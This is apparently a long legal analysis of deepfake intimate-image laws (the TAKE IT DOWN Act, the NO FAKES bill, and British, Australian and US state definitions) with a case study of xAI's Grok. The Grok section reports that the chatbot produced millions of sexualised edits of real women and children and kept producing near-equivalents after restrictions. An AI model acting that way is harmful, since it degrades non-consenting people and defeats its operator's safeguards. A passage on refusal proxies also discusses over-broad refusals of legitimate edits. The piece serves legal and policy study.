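The federal definition of an intimate depiction covers, among other things, the uncovered genitals "of an identifiable individual". In case A, the nudified photograph, the face belongs to a real woman but the genitals were generated by software. Read literally, the definition does not cover the picture, because the genitals in it are not those of any real person.

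That reading would exempt the images Congress most wanted to prohibit. A digital forgery must be an intimate depiction, so the forgery offence would cover little beyond edited versions of real nudes. Courts avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of most of its effect, and would probably take "of" to mean "shown as belonging to". A drafter can avoid the problem by stating that the body need not be the person's own.

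A face swap puts one real person's face on another real person's body. *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, from C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, discusses whether the Act protects both women in such an image. The Act clearly can protect the woman whose face appears. The woman whose body appears is also shown "in part", but she is identifiable only if the picture shows something distinctive, such as a tattoo.

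Even if a tattoo identifies the woman whose body was used, it is hard to call the picture a digital forgery of her, because nobody would mistake a picture with another woman's face for an authentic picture of her. Prosecutors would have to use the offence for authentic images and argue that the part of the picture showing her body is still authentic. If the body came from commercial pornography, that charge would probably fail too, because the Act excludes what a person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

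The woman whose real genitals are shown may therefore have less protection than the woman whose face is shown. This makes sense if the law is meant to stop people degrading others through their image, since viewers will think of the woman whose face they see, but it makes less sense if the law is meant to keep sexual parts of the body private.

### Can victims sue over a fake?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly let victims sue the people who publish fakes of them. The 2022 civil action might, but the law does not mention fakes, and the Congressional Research Service considered the question unsettled in May 2025, as did the attorneys general's association that August. If it does cover fakes, a victim can claim $150,000 without proving the size of her losses, recover her legal fees and ask for an order that the defendant stop. The defendant must have known that she did not consent, or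 recklessly disregarded the possibility.

The argument against coverage is that in 2025 Congress created separate crimes for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" but left the 2022 law unchanged. Courts generally presume that different terms in a statute have different meanings, so a court could conclude that Congress wanted to reserve the civil action for people whose real intimate images someone had disclosed.

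The argument that the 2022 law covers digital forgeries starts from their definition as "any intimate visual depiction" made by certain means. If forgeries are a kind of intimate depiction, the law covers them because it covers intimate depictions. The heading of the other offence supports this, since Congress would not have needed to write "authentic" before "intimate visual depictions" if the phrase already excluded fakes.

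The second argument seems stronger, because a phrase that excluded all fakes could not sensibly define them. Defendants can also point to the 2022 law's definition of a "depicted individual" as someone "whose body appears" in the image, which fits a face swap badly and an image generated from scratch even worse. However, the law gives the right to sue to "an individual whose intimate visual depiction is disclosed", and uses the defined term only in an exception for commercial pornography. This careless drafting also hurts victims, because the same definition contains the helpful words about accompanying information.

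Some victims can avoid the question by suing under state law. New York, for example, allows civil claims over authentic images and forgeries. The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would settle the question nationally by guaranteeing a civil claim for forgeries.

### Composites, lookalikes, characters and the dead

Suppose a user blends a colleague's face with a film star's and puts the result on a nude body. Most viewers see a stranger, but people in the office see their colleague. The federal realism test relies on a reasonable person's judgment but does not specify how well that person knows the colleague. Her friends are the most likely to recognise her, but also the most likely to notice that her face has been altered. If courts assume that the reasonable person would notice what a friend would, even a slightly blended image will fail the test.

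Lookalike cases are easier to decide when a real performer is involved. If a woman who resembles a film star consents to appear in a pornographic film, she is the only person who appears in it, and the star has no claim under the Act. With an image generator there is no performer, and a user who asks for "a woman who looks exactly like" the star is asking for the star's likeness, even if the user insists that it isn't her.

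Resemblance can also be accidental. In case F, the nude of an adult who does not exist, the invented face will sometimes resemble that of a real woman the user has never heard of. Her acquaintances may not believe it is a coincidence. The crime requires the publisher to act "knowingly", which probably protects someone who did not know she existed. The takedown duty does not depend on what the publisher knew, so if it covers forgeries at all, she could still ask for the picture's removal.

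If an actor plays a fictional character with her own face, a realistic nude of the character is also a realistic nude of the actor, even if it uses the character's name. If heavy prosthetics hide her face, the picture may show only the character. The Act covers a nude of a video game character modelled on a scan of an actor only if the picture could pass for a photograph of the actor.

Under the 2022 civil action, a representative of the estate, a family member or another person the court appoints can take over a dead person's rights. The criminal statute does not mention the dead. Proof that publication harmed the identifiable individual makes little sense after death, but prosecutors can instead prove an intent to cause harm, and the statute does not specify to whom. They could therefore try to use it against someone who publishes a fake of a dead woman to torment her husband, if a court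 accepts that "individual" includes the dead.

In the last case, a user types a colleague's name into an image generator that wasn't trained on pictures of her, and gets a nude of someone who looks nothing like her. The prompt shows that the user wanted a nude of the colleague, but the image doesn't depict her. If the user posts it with her name, people who have never met her may believe it is her, and she suffers much the same humiliation as the woman in case A. Even a statute that considers captions may not help her, because these laws generally use the caption to identify a person who is already in the image. Defamation law, which covers false statements about people, might help her more.

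### Definitions based on likeness

Some newer proposals protect a person's likeness whether or not the content is intimate. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give everyone a property right over *digital replicas* of their voice and appearance. A replica is a highly realistic computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must show something the person did not do, or materially alter the fundamental character of something they did.

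This definition avoids two of the problems with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Nobody has to ask whose body is shown, or whether the victim "appears", because the definition requires that she was absent from the original scene. The bill still does not specify who must find the likeness readily identifiable. The word "readily" would probably exclude a picture that only the victim recognises, and perhaps a blended face.

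The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the bill was awaiting consideration by the full Senate in July. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* adds that a few senators had First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before a full vote.

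Those concerns are understandable, because a definition that doesn't require nudity covers a lot of content. The bikini edit in case B, the removed head covering in case C and the realistic joke about a shirtless politician in case D could all count as digital replicas. The bill relies on exceptions for news, documentary, satire and similar uses to permit legitimate work, but these exceptions don't apply if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct.

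It also treats a likeness as something people can license and inherit. "Individual" means a human being, "living or dead", and the right lasts for ten years after death. Heirs can renew it in five-year periods, up to a limit of 70 years, if they show that they have been making authorised public use of the likeness. This condition suits a singer's estate much better than the parents of a dead teenager. According to *Right of Publicity* (2023), Louisiana's 2022 law gives everyone an inheritable right in their identity, but its definition of a digital replica mentions only professional performers.

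The identity element creates a loophole in the NO FAKES bill's rules on software. A tool is unlawful if its maker designs or markets it to replicate "a specifically identified individual" without permission, or if it has little other commercial use. This protects general-purpose image generators. It also seems to protect an app that generates nude images of anyone whose photograph the user uploads, since the app isn't designed or marketed to replicate a particular person.

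Denmark's government introduced a comparable bill on 8 October 2026, after a political agreement in June 2025. It would ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. Satire, parody and social criticism would remain legal unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others (Euronews, *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes*, 2026). The bill still needed parliament's approval (The News International, *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent*, 2026), but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026).

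The Danish and American proposals would both cover a realistic nude of a real person, regardless of whose body it shows. Their realism requirements would exclude the nude caricature in case E, and neither would protect the invented adult in case F unless she resembles a real person.

### What an AI model can know about identity

An AI model asked to edit a photograph gets information only from the user, who wants the edited picture. A court, by contrast, can call the victim's husband as a witness, and a platform at least has a signed complaint from someone who says she is the victim.

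In case A a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, and in case G a woman does the same with a photograph of herself. If the man writes "this is me" or "she's my wife and she's fine with it", his request may look nearly identical to hers. The model could ask for evidence, but a selfie with a handwritten note is easy to fake with another image generator. The NO FAKES bill would require licences to be in writing and signed, but a model can't tell who signed a scanned licence. The surgeon in case H has the same difficulty proving that a patient agreed.

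Age is even harder to determine. A face gives only a rough estimate, since many 17-year-olds look 20 and vice versa. The user's word is weak evidence, because anyone seeking an illegal image has a reason to lie. Mistaking a minor for an adult can result in an image of an identifiable minor, for which the law is far stricter.

Names are poor evidence of whether a person is identifiable. Thousands of people may share one, and a model may be able to depict a famous person from their name but not a private individual. If famous names are blocked, a user can still describe the star of a particular film. A model also cannot check that a face it has invented belongs to nobody without searching a database of everyone's faces, which would itself be a serious invasion of privacy.

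A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by having the model check only whether a photograph seems to show a real person. The model can then refuse case A without identifying the woman. This test is a workable substitute for the legal element, but it is broader. It also catches the adult editing her own picture, the surgeon, and someone who uploads a realistic portrait of a person who never existed. Whether those refusals are overreach or a reasonable tradeoff depends on what the developer wants the rule to achieve.

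The substitute fails when the person is identified only after the image is made. On a service that allows nudity, a user can ask for a realistic nude with no face, and the model has no sign that a real person is involved. The user can then post the picture with a colleague's name underneath.

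## What counts as intimate content

A realistic fake of an identifiable woman breaks most of these laws only if it is also intimate. Legislatures define intimacy with closed lists, general standards or a mixture of the two. Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that some use the term "intimate" and others "explicit", which changes the scope of what they study.

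### The federal list

The definition that the TAKE IT DOWN Act borrows from the 2022 civil action, in the U.S. Code, is a closed list. An image of an identifiable individual is intimate if it shows any of the following:

- the person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or a "post-pubescent female nipple"
- bodily sexual fluids on the person's body or coming from it
- the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct

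An image taken in a public place counts as intimate only if the person did not voluntarily display what it shows, or did not consent to the sexual conduct in it. A photograph of a woman sunbathing naked on a public beach therefore doesn't count, but a photograph of a woman whose dress slips in the street may.

The list covers most versions of case A, the nudified photograph, but it leaves out buttocks, so a fake nude seen from behind may not count. It also doesn't define "uncovered". If someone puts a black bar over the nipples, the defence can argue that the picture shows nothing uncovered. The list normally excludes case B, the bikini edit, because a bikini covers every body part on it. It normally excludes case C, the removed head covering, as well.

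The list doesn't mention underwear or buttocks. Congress had covered both in a 2004 law against secretly photographing people on federal property, which protects "naked or undergarment clad" private areas, including buttocks. A court would probably infer that Congress left both out on purpose in 2022.

The federal list is partly open-ended because "sexually explicit conduct" includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and "lascivious" is a general standard. Such an exhibition may not require nudity. In 1993 the Justice Department argued for a narrow reading of the phrase in a case about videos of clothed girls. Congress responded the next year by declaring, in text printed in the U.S. Code, that the phrase "is not limited to nude exhibitions" or to images in which the outline of the body shows through clothing.

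A prosecutor could cite that declaration against an edit that shows a woman in a bikini and is framed around her crotch. The defence would reply that the declaration concerned images of children, and that Congress would hardly have written "uncovered" in the first item if covered areas counted too. An edit that just shows a woman standing on a beach in a bikini falls outside the list under either argument.

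Congress also misplaced the third item, putting it under the item on sexual fluids, where it makes no grammatical sense. The Code prints the note "So in original" beside it. A defendant could argue that sexual conduct counts only when fluids are visible, though a court would probably treat the placement as a drafting error.

### A reasonable person in England and Wales

The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* protects people in England and Wales against the sharing of photographs and films that show, or appear to show, them in an "intimate state". Parliament added the definition of that term in 2023, and it took effect in January 2024. The definition begins with two general standards, under which an image qualifies if the person is taking part in an act that a reasonable person would consider sexual, or is "doing a thing which a reasonable person would consider to be sexual".

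The definition then lists exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts, along with using the toilet and related personal care. It treats a body part as exposed in three further situations:

- The part is visible through wet or transparent clothing.
- Only underwear covers it.
- Something other than clothing, such as a hand, an object or a digital alteration, hides an area no larger than underwear typically would.

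The last of these closes the black-bar loophole in the federal list.

Finally, the definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". An earlier British law had a similar exclusion, and the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* give the example of kissing, which may be sexual but often happens in public. The current exclusion does not apply to breastfeeding, because Parliament did not want women to lose protection just because breastfeeding happens in public.

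Case A clearly meets this definition, whichever way the woman is facing. Case B probably doesn't. A bikini leaves part of the breasts and buttocks exposed, so the picture meets the list, but the definition excludes what people ordinarily see in public. A transparent bikini would still meet the definition because people don't ordinarily wear one in public, and so would underwear with exactly the same cut as an ordinary bikini. Someone who made a picture of that underwear could therefore argue that it is swimwear. A court could check how a shop sold a real garment, but it can't do this for a generated one.

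It is also unclear how much of the scene a court should consider when applying the exclusion, since bikinis are common on beaches but rare in offices. The words "of a kind" suggest that the court should consider the type of thing shown, so a picture of a woman in a bikini at her desk would be excluded. But if the edit also puts her in a sexual pose, the general standard can cover the picture, and the exclusion no longer helps the defendant because people don't ordinarily see that pose in public. In case B, the pose may therefore matter more than the amount of skin shown.

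Case C falls outside the definition because hair is not on the list and people see it in public every day. Case D, the realistic picture of a shirtless politician, probably falls outside it if the politician is a man. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Bassett*, a 2008 voyeurism case, that "breasts" did not include the exposed male chest, according to the LCCSA's case summary (2008).

Lists that treat men's and women's bodies differently are hard to apply to some people. The Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab asked the Australian government to clarify how its list applied to transgender and intersex people who do not identify as female. The same question applies to the phrase "female nipple" in U.S. federal law.

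### Australia and religious attire

Australia's definition covers images of private parts of the body, of private activities such as undressing or bathing, and of people without attire of religious or cultural significance that they consistently wear in public. Parliament introduced this definition in the *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Act 2018* and kept it in the *Online Safety Act 2021*.

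The third branch depends on what the person depicted covers in public for religious or cultural reasons, rather than on a list or a general standard of what is sexual. A woman's hair, for example, is intimate only if she always covers it in public. This protects what a particular person has chosen to keep private. But neither a person nor an AI model can tell from a photograph whether its subject wears a headscarf every day or put one on for a wedding. The branch also leaves out people who cover themselves for other reasons, such as a woman who wears a scarf because chemotherapy has made her hair fall out, though she may feel just as exposed without it.

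All three branches require circumstances in which an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. This requirement is easy to apply to a photograph taken through a bedroom window, but harder to apply to an edited picture, which shows circumstances that never existed. Suppose someone edits a street photograph of a Muslim woman to remove her hijab. If the test concerns the setting shown, the defence can argue that nobody expects privacy on a busy street. If it concerns her state of dress, she would expect privacy whenever she was without the hijab.

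The second reading is better because the Act applies whether or not someone has altered the material, and the first would exclude even a nudified photograph if the original was taken outdoors.

The three definitions probably treat the first three test cases as follows.

| Case | Federal list | England and Wales | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, nudified photograph | Inside, but doubtful from behind | Inside | Inside |
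| B, bikini | Outside, unless lascivious | Outside, unless transparent or in a sexual pose | Doubtful |
| C, head covering | Outside | Outside | Inside, if she consistently wears it in public |

### "Partially nude" in Massachusetts

Drafters often learn what a list has missed when a court acquits someone or dismisses a charge. In August 2010, passengers on the Boston transit system complained that a man was taking pictures up women's skirts with his phone. Police put a female officer in a skirt on a trolley as a decoy and arrested Michael Robertson. Prosecutors charged him under a 2004 law against secretly photographing a person "who is nude or partially nude" where that person could reasonably expect privacy. The law defined partial nudity as the exposure of the genitals, buttocks, pubic area or most of the female breast.

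In *Commonwealth v. Robertson* (2014), prosecutors argued that a woman's private parts are exposed to a camera held under her skirt. Massachusetts's highest court disagreed, reasoning that the law applied to photographing a person who was partially nude, and that a woman sitting on a trolley in a skirt is fully dressed, whatever a hidden camera can see. The court accepted that women could reasonably expect strangers not to photograph them this way, but held that the law as written did not cover it.

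Legislators passed an amendment the next day, and the governor signed it on 7 March. The new offence covers secretly photographing intimate parts "under or around" a person's clothing, whether those parts are naked or covered. The wording now depends on what the photographer did rather than how the victim was dressed, a change similar to the one Fuller had proposed for sleeping in the station.

The amendment passed quickly because the court had identified exactly which words were inadequate, hardly anyone defended the conduct, and bills to address it were already before the legislature. But the amendment could not apply to what Robertson had already done, and it would not cover nudification, which does not involve photographing the victim under her clothes. The federal definition would have covered Robertson's pictures only if the women had been wearing no underwear.

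Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes another gap by making it a crime to share a picture of someone that has, or appears to have, semen on it. The person may be fully clothed, so the "intimate state" definition could miss such a picture. The US federal list already covers at least some of these images through its item on sexual fluids. As of July 2026, the British offence had not taken effect.

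### Grok and the bikini

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched a feature that let people on his social network X edit posted images with its chatbot, Grok. Users could request an edit in a public reply, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users asked Grok to remove the clothes of real women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual positions. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

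Many of these edits were versions of case B. The federal list did not cover an ordinary bikini, and the British definition probably excluded one. xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but a picture of a woman in swimwear is not obviously pornographic. X's first response relied on this gap, intentionally or not. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot promised action against people who used Grok to make "illegal content", which did nothing for an adult whose bikini picture was legal.

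France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were among the countries that opened investigations. The European Commission later began a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 12 January the British government announced that it would make creating or requesting non-consensual intimate images "priority offences", which place stronger duties on platforms (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Parliament later amended the sharing offence but did not change its list of body parts or its exclusion for things seen in public, so an image edited to show someone in a plain bikini probably still falls outside that offence.

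X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it said that nobody could ask Grok's X account for images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This rule is a general standard with one example, and is much broader than any of the statutes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. It is debatable whether those garments are "revealing", but Grok behaved much as it would under a closed list containing only bikinis.

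X applied the rule only to Grok's account on X, so people could still generate sexual images privately in the Grok app and on its website. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a second commitment, to block the generation of images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. That commitment depends on the statutory definitions, so it has the same gaps.

The problem continued after January. In June, *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported research showing that users could still obtain fake nudes. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

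### Where the figure of 3 million comes from

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the best-known estimate of the scale of the episode, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The centre, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier marked 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. Staff used AI to find sexualised images of children, then confirmed by hand that 101 showed a person clearly under 18. To get its estimates, the centre multiplied each share of the sample by the 4.6 million total.

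Sampling error has little effect on the 65% figure because the sample is so large. It has more effect on the estimate for images of children, which is based on only 101 images and has a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The classifier adds some error too. It had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of its positive labels that were right with the share of sexualised images it found.

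The definition affects the headline figure far more. The centre counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Two other analyses used different definitions and obtained different shares. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted people in "minimal attire", and Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women.

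| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised photorealistic images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |

The analyses covered somewhat different days, so the definitions don't explain the whole difference. Even the lowest share implies at least 1.8 million images.

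None of these figures is a count of illegal images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many pictures showed real people, how many of those people had consented, or how many were already wearing a bikini in the original. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an anti-sexual-violence organisation still cited the estimate to Minnesota legislators considering a ban on nudification tools. The ban defines nudity using the state's own list of intimate parts.

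Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

### The case for a broad definition

Supporters of a broad definition say that the victim is injured by being sexualised against her will, however much skin the picture shows, so the definition should not depend on a list of body parts. Musk, who posted a bikini picture of himself, seemed to regard the complaints as humourless, but Lawfare observed that he had consented to his picture and the women had not consented to theirs.

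A study of what users asked for after X's restrictions supports this argument. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and examined some 50,000 in which it had produced an image. In about 3% of these, a user had asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. The researchers then sorted the requests into overlapping types:

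| Type of edit | Share of these conversations |
|---|---|
| Making clothing more revealing | 60.4% |
| Changing to a sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothing or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| Changing the pose or angle | 20.2% |
| Making the material transparent or otherwise altering it | 14.7% |
| Replacing clothes with swimwear | 5.2% |

A definition limited to nudity would miss many of these images, and adding swimwear would catch few of the rest because most of the edits changed something else. X's bikini rule might explain the low figure for swimwear, if it led users to switch to other clothes, but there is no comparable count from before the rule. Fontana and colleagues also found that users often combined several small changes, each of which might look harmless alone. They recommend judging the whole conversation, including the original photograph and the cumulative effect of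 the edits, which is easier under a general standard than under a list.

### The objection from fair warning

Critics reply that a broad standard gives no fair warning. "Uncovered nipple" is clear in most cases, while "sexualised" depends on who is looking. A swimwear shop that lets customers try on a bikini virtually, a fashion editor who shortens a skirt and the satirist in case D would all have to guess whether the standard covers their pictures. A platform facing a 48-hour deadline would have even more reason to delete pictures before reviewing them. The same picture may also be acceptable in one setting and not in another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI image filters, treats swimwear as a possible reason to block a picture, but its policies range from a strict family-safe standard to one for lingerie advertising.

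Fontana and colleagues' study also provides some evidence for this objection. Three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations using the same instructions. Their agreement on whether Grok had produced the requested imagery was 0.736, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is usually called substantial, but it is a weak basis for sending someone to prison. Part of the disagreement came from missing images and uncertainty about whether the person was real, so the score doesn't only measure disagreement about the word "intimate". But the annotators also disagreed about whether images were intimate and whether an edit had made them more intimate.

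The AI model Qwen3.5 had more trouble. The researchers first used it to flag conversations, and a human reviewer rejected 1,117 of its 2,643 positive results, or 42%. They wanted a sensitive filter and planned to remove the false positives by hand. A service that automatically blocked everything the model flagged would block the false positives too.

American courts have accepted some general standards for sexual content and rejected others. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court dismissed the argument that "lascivious" was too vague for a child pornography statute. Three years later, in *Reno v. ACLU*, it struck down a ban on sending "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to minors online, partly because Congress had not defined those terms. A law against sexualised images of fully covered adults would be closer to *Reno*, since it would cover many more ordinary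 pictures, although the requirement of a real, non-consenting victim would narrow it.

The objection is weaker when the penalty is milder. A person who misjudges what "revealing" means under X's rule gets no picture from Grok, and Australia's scheme usually imposes a removal order or a civil penalty. A legislature could therefore use a broad definition for takedowns and civil claims and a narrower one for crimes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses a single definition of "intimate visual depiction" for both its crimes and its takedown duty, so broadening it to help victims get pictures removed would also expose more people to prosecution.

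Even a broad standard does not protect everyone its supporters want it to protect. If a man with a raincoat fetish edits a colleague's photograph to put her in a raincoat, he has sexualised her against her will, and if he tells her so she may be as distressed as the woman in case B. But a reasonable person would see only a woman in a raincoat, so the standard would not cover the picture.

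## Consent, intent and exceptions

A ban on realistic intimate images of identifiable people would also cover legitimate images, such as a woman's edited picture of herself (case G), a surgeon's preview (case H), a detective's evidence file and some news photographs from wars. Drafters could narrow the definition of "intimate" to exclude these, but that would also exclude abusive versions of the same pictures. They usually keep the definition and add elements about how someone obtained or shared the picture. The law may apply only if the person shown did not consent, could reasonably expect privacy, or suffered harm that the publisher intended or caused. It may also exclude matters of public concern and list specific exceptions. Each addition reduces overreach but also gives a defendant something to dispute.

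### A broad ban with a generous exception

A drafter might try to avoid these elements by writing a broad ban and exempting anything worthwhile. Congress did this in 1999 with a law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. Congress was targeting "crush videos", which show people crushing small animals for viewers' sexual gratification. But the wording covered any depiction of someone intentionally wounding or killing an animal, if the act was illegal where the depiction was made, sold or possessed. The law exempted depictions with serious religious, political, scientific, educational, journalistic, historical or artistic value.

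The Supreme Court struck the law down as overbroad in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about dogfighting videos. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so the law covered a hunting video sold there even if the hunt had been lawful where it took place. The government relied on the exception for material with serious value, but the Court replied that many hunting videos are just entertainment, and that the First Amendment protects most speech even without such value. The government also promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court refused to uphold the law on that basis.

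The serious-value exception in the 1999 law came from the legal test for obscenity. In that test, lack of serious value is only one of three conditions, but in the 1999 law the exception was almost the only limit on what the law covered. A similar exception would work badly for intimate images, because a couple's holiday snapshot has no serious value and they should still be free to share it. A consent element excludes the snapshot from the prohibition without anyone having to judge its merit.

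### The elements that saved four state laws

State laws against sharing real intimate images have done much better in court. The states first argued that the First Amendment does not protect such images, but the highest courts of Minnesota and Vermont refused to recognise a new category of unprotected speech, partly because of *Stevens*. Whether the laws were constitutional therefore depended on their elements.

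The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v Casillas* (2020) lists those elements most fully. Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's login details to get into her cloud storage, where he found a video of her having sex with another man. She warned him that sharing it was a crime, but he sent it to 44 people and posted it online.

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to intentionally share an intimate image of an identifiable person when the sharer knows or reasonably should know that the person does not consent. The sharer must also have known, or had reason to know, that the image came from circumstances in which the person could expect privacy. The basic offence does not require intent to harm, but an intent to harass makes it a felony.

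The Minnesota Court of Appeals had struck the law down because it did not require intent to harm and allowed conviction for negligence about consent. Publishers and booksellers made the same objections in a brief described by the Media Coalition, which added that the great majority of states with such laws require intent to harm.

The state's supreme court reversed that decision and upheld the law under strict scrutiny. It relied on the law's precise definitions, its restriction to images shared deliberately, without consent and despite an expectation of privacy, and its seven exceptions, which protect police, doctors, journalists and researchers, among others. The court was less convincing on negligence. It said that the law does not punish negligent or reckless sharing. The sharing itself must be deliberate, but a person can still be convicted for carelessly assuming that the subject agreed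 to it. The court added that getting consent is easy: "Simply ask permission." Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification tools leaves out both consent and scienter.

In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law with no intent-to-harm element in a case where the defendant had a sympathetic motive. Bethany Austin had found nude pictures that a neighbour had sent to Austin's fiancé. After the wedding was called off, he told relatives that Austin was to blame. She responded with a letter giving her side and enclosed four of the pictures as proof. The court held that the legislature did not have to require malice, because the neighbour lost the same privacy whatever Austin's reasons. It found the law narrow enough without that requirement because it covered only private sexual images that someone shared on purpose when they knew or should have known that the person shown had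 not consented.

In *Austin*, the Illinois court applied only intermediate scrutiny, but Minnesota's applied strict scrutiny. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, recommends *Austin* as a model for other courts.

A Texas appeals court struck down the state's 2015 intimate-image law in April 2018 because the law applied regardless of the poster's intent. The state's highest criminal court reversed that ruling in *Ex parte Jones* (2021), reading the law narrowly so that it would not cover people who passed on a picture without realising it was private. The law also required that the disclosure harm the person shown. The 2021 opinion is nonprecedential, so it does not bind other courts.

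Vermont's law was the only one of the four that required an intent to harm. It applies to someone who knowingly discloses a nude or sexual image without consent and intends to "harm, harass, intimidate, threaten, or coerce" the person shown. It also requires that the disclosure would harm a reasonable person. The state's supreme court upheld the law in 2018.

| State | Intent to harm | State of mind about consent | Harm |
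|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Not for the basic offence | Knew or should have known | Not required |
| Illinois | Not required | Knew or should have known | Not required |
| Texas (2015 law) | Not required | Narrowed by the court | Must have occurred |
| Vermont | Required | Knew | Would harm a reasonable person |

All four laws required deliberate sharing and a lack of consent, and none covered pictures in which the person could not expect privacy. Intent to harm was evidently not essential. The Congressional Research Service counted six state high courts that had upheld such laws by May 2025, those in these four states plus Indiana and Nebraska.

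### Money, amusement and other motives

An intent-to-harm element protects people like Austin, if a jury believes them, but it also creates a loophole. The owner of a website that reposts leaked nudes can say he wanted advertising revenue and did not intend to harm women he had never met. A man who shares a picture in a group chat can say he wanted to make his friends laugh. The Illinois court, quoted in *Casillas*, observed that people share such images for profit, notoriety or entertainment, or for no particular reason.

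Vermont's law raises the maximum sentence from two years to five for someone who discloses an image for financial profit. But prosecutors must still prove intent to harm, because the more serious offence builds on the basic one. A poster who cares only about money could therefore argue that he has committed neither offence.

Prosecutors can ask a jury to infer intent from what any poster would expect to happen, and a defendant's own statements can make that inference easier. Rebekah VanBuren, the defendant in the Vermont case, threatened to ruin the woman whose pictures she had posted, and asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson". The website owner is unlikely to make such statements.

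The TAKE IT DOWN Act closes much of this loophole. For images of adults, prosecutors can prove either that the publisher intended harm or that publication caused psychological, financial or reputational harm to the person shown. In a memorandum urging House members to pass the bill, Slade Bond (2025), a lawyer and former Justice Department official, defended the second option by arguing that strangers who spread these images often have no wish to harm or harass anyone.

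If a statute requires proof of actual harm, the victim may have to describe her distress in court, and there may be little harm to prove if she never learns about the picture. Vermont's test of what would harm a reasonable person avoids both problems, but Vermont also requires intent.

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, law professor Miers objects that the federal version makes guilt depend on what happens after publication, even if the speaker acted in good faith. That is a fair criticism of the harm element alone, but prosecutors must also prove the other elements, including that the publisher acted knowingly.

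### Consent to what, and privacy from whom?

A woman who lets her boyfriend photograph her has not agreed to let him publish the picture. Vermont's law and the federal Act both make this explicit. The effect of withdrawing consent is less clear. Miers gives the example of a person who agrees to appear in a documentary and later objects to its continued distribution. The Act does not specify how such a person must notify the filmmaker, or whether showing the film again counts as a new publication.

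The required state of mind about consent matters most for people who repost images. Suppose a man finds a nude image of a woman on a website and shares it, assuming that she posted it herself. In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), the Vermont Supreme Court interpreted the state's law to require knowledge that she did not consent, so he would have a defence even if his assumption was careless. In Minnesota he could be convicted if he should have known that she did not consent. Minnesota's rule gives reposters a reason to check, while Vermont's protects both people who make honest mistakes and people who deliberately avoid asking.

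Vermont lost its case against VanBuren over the requirement of an expectation of privacy. The complainant had sent nude pictures of herself through Facebook Messenger to Anthony Coon, a former partner. VanBuren, who described herself as his girlfriend, got into his account without permission through a password saved on her phone, posted the pictures publicly and tagged the complainant.

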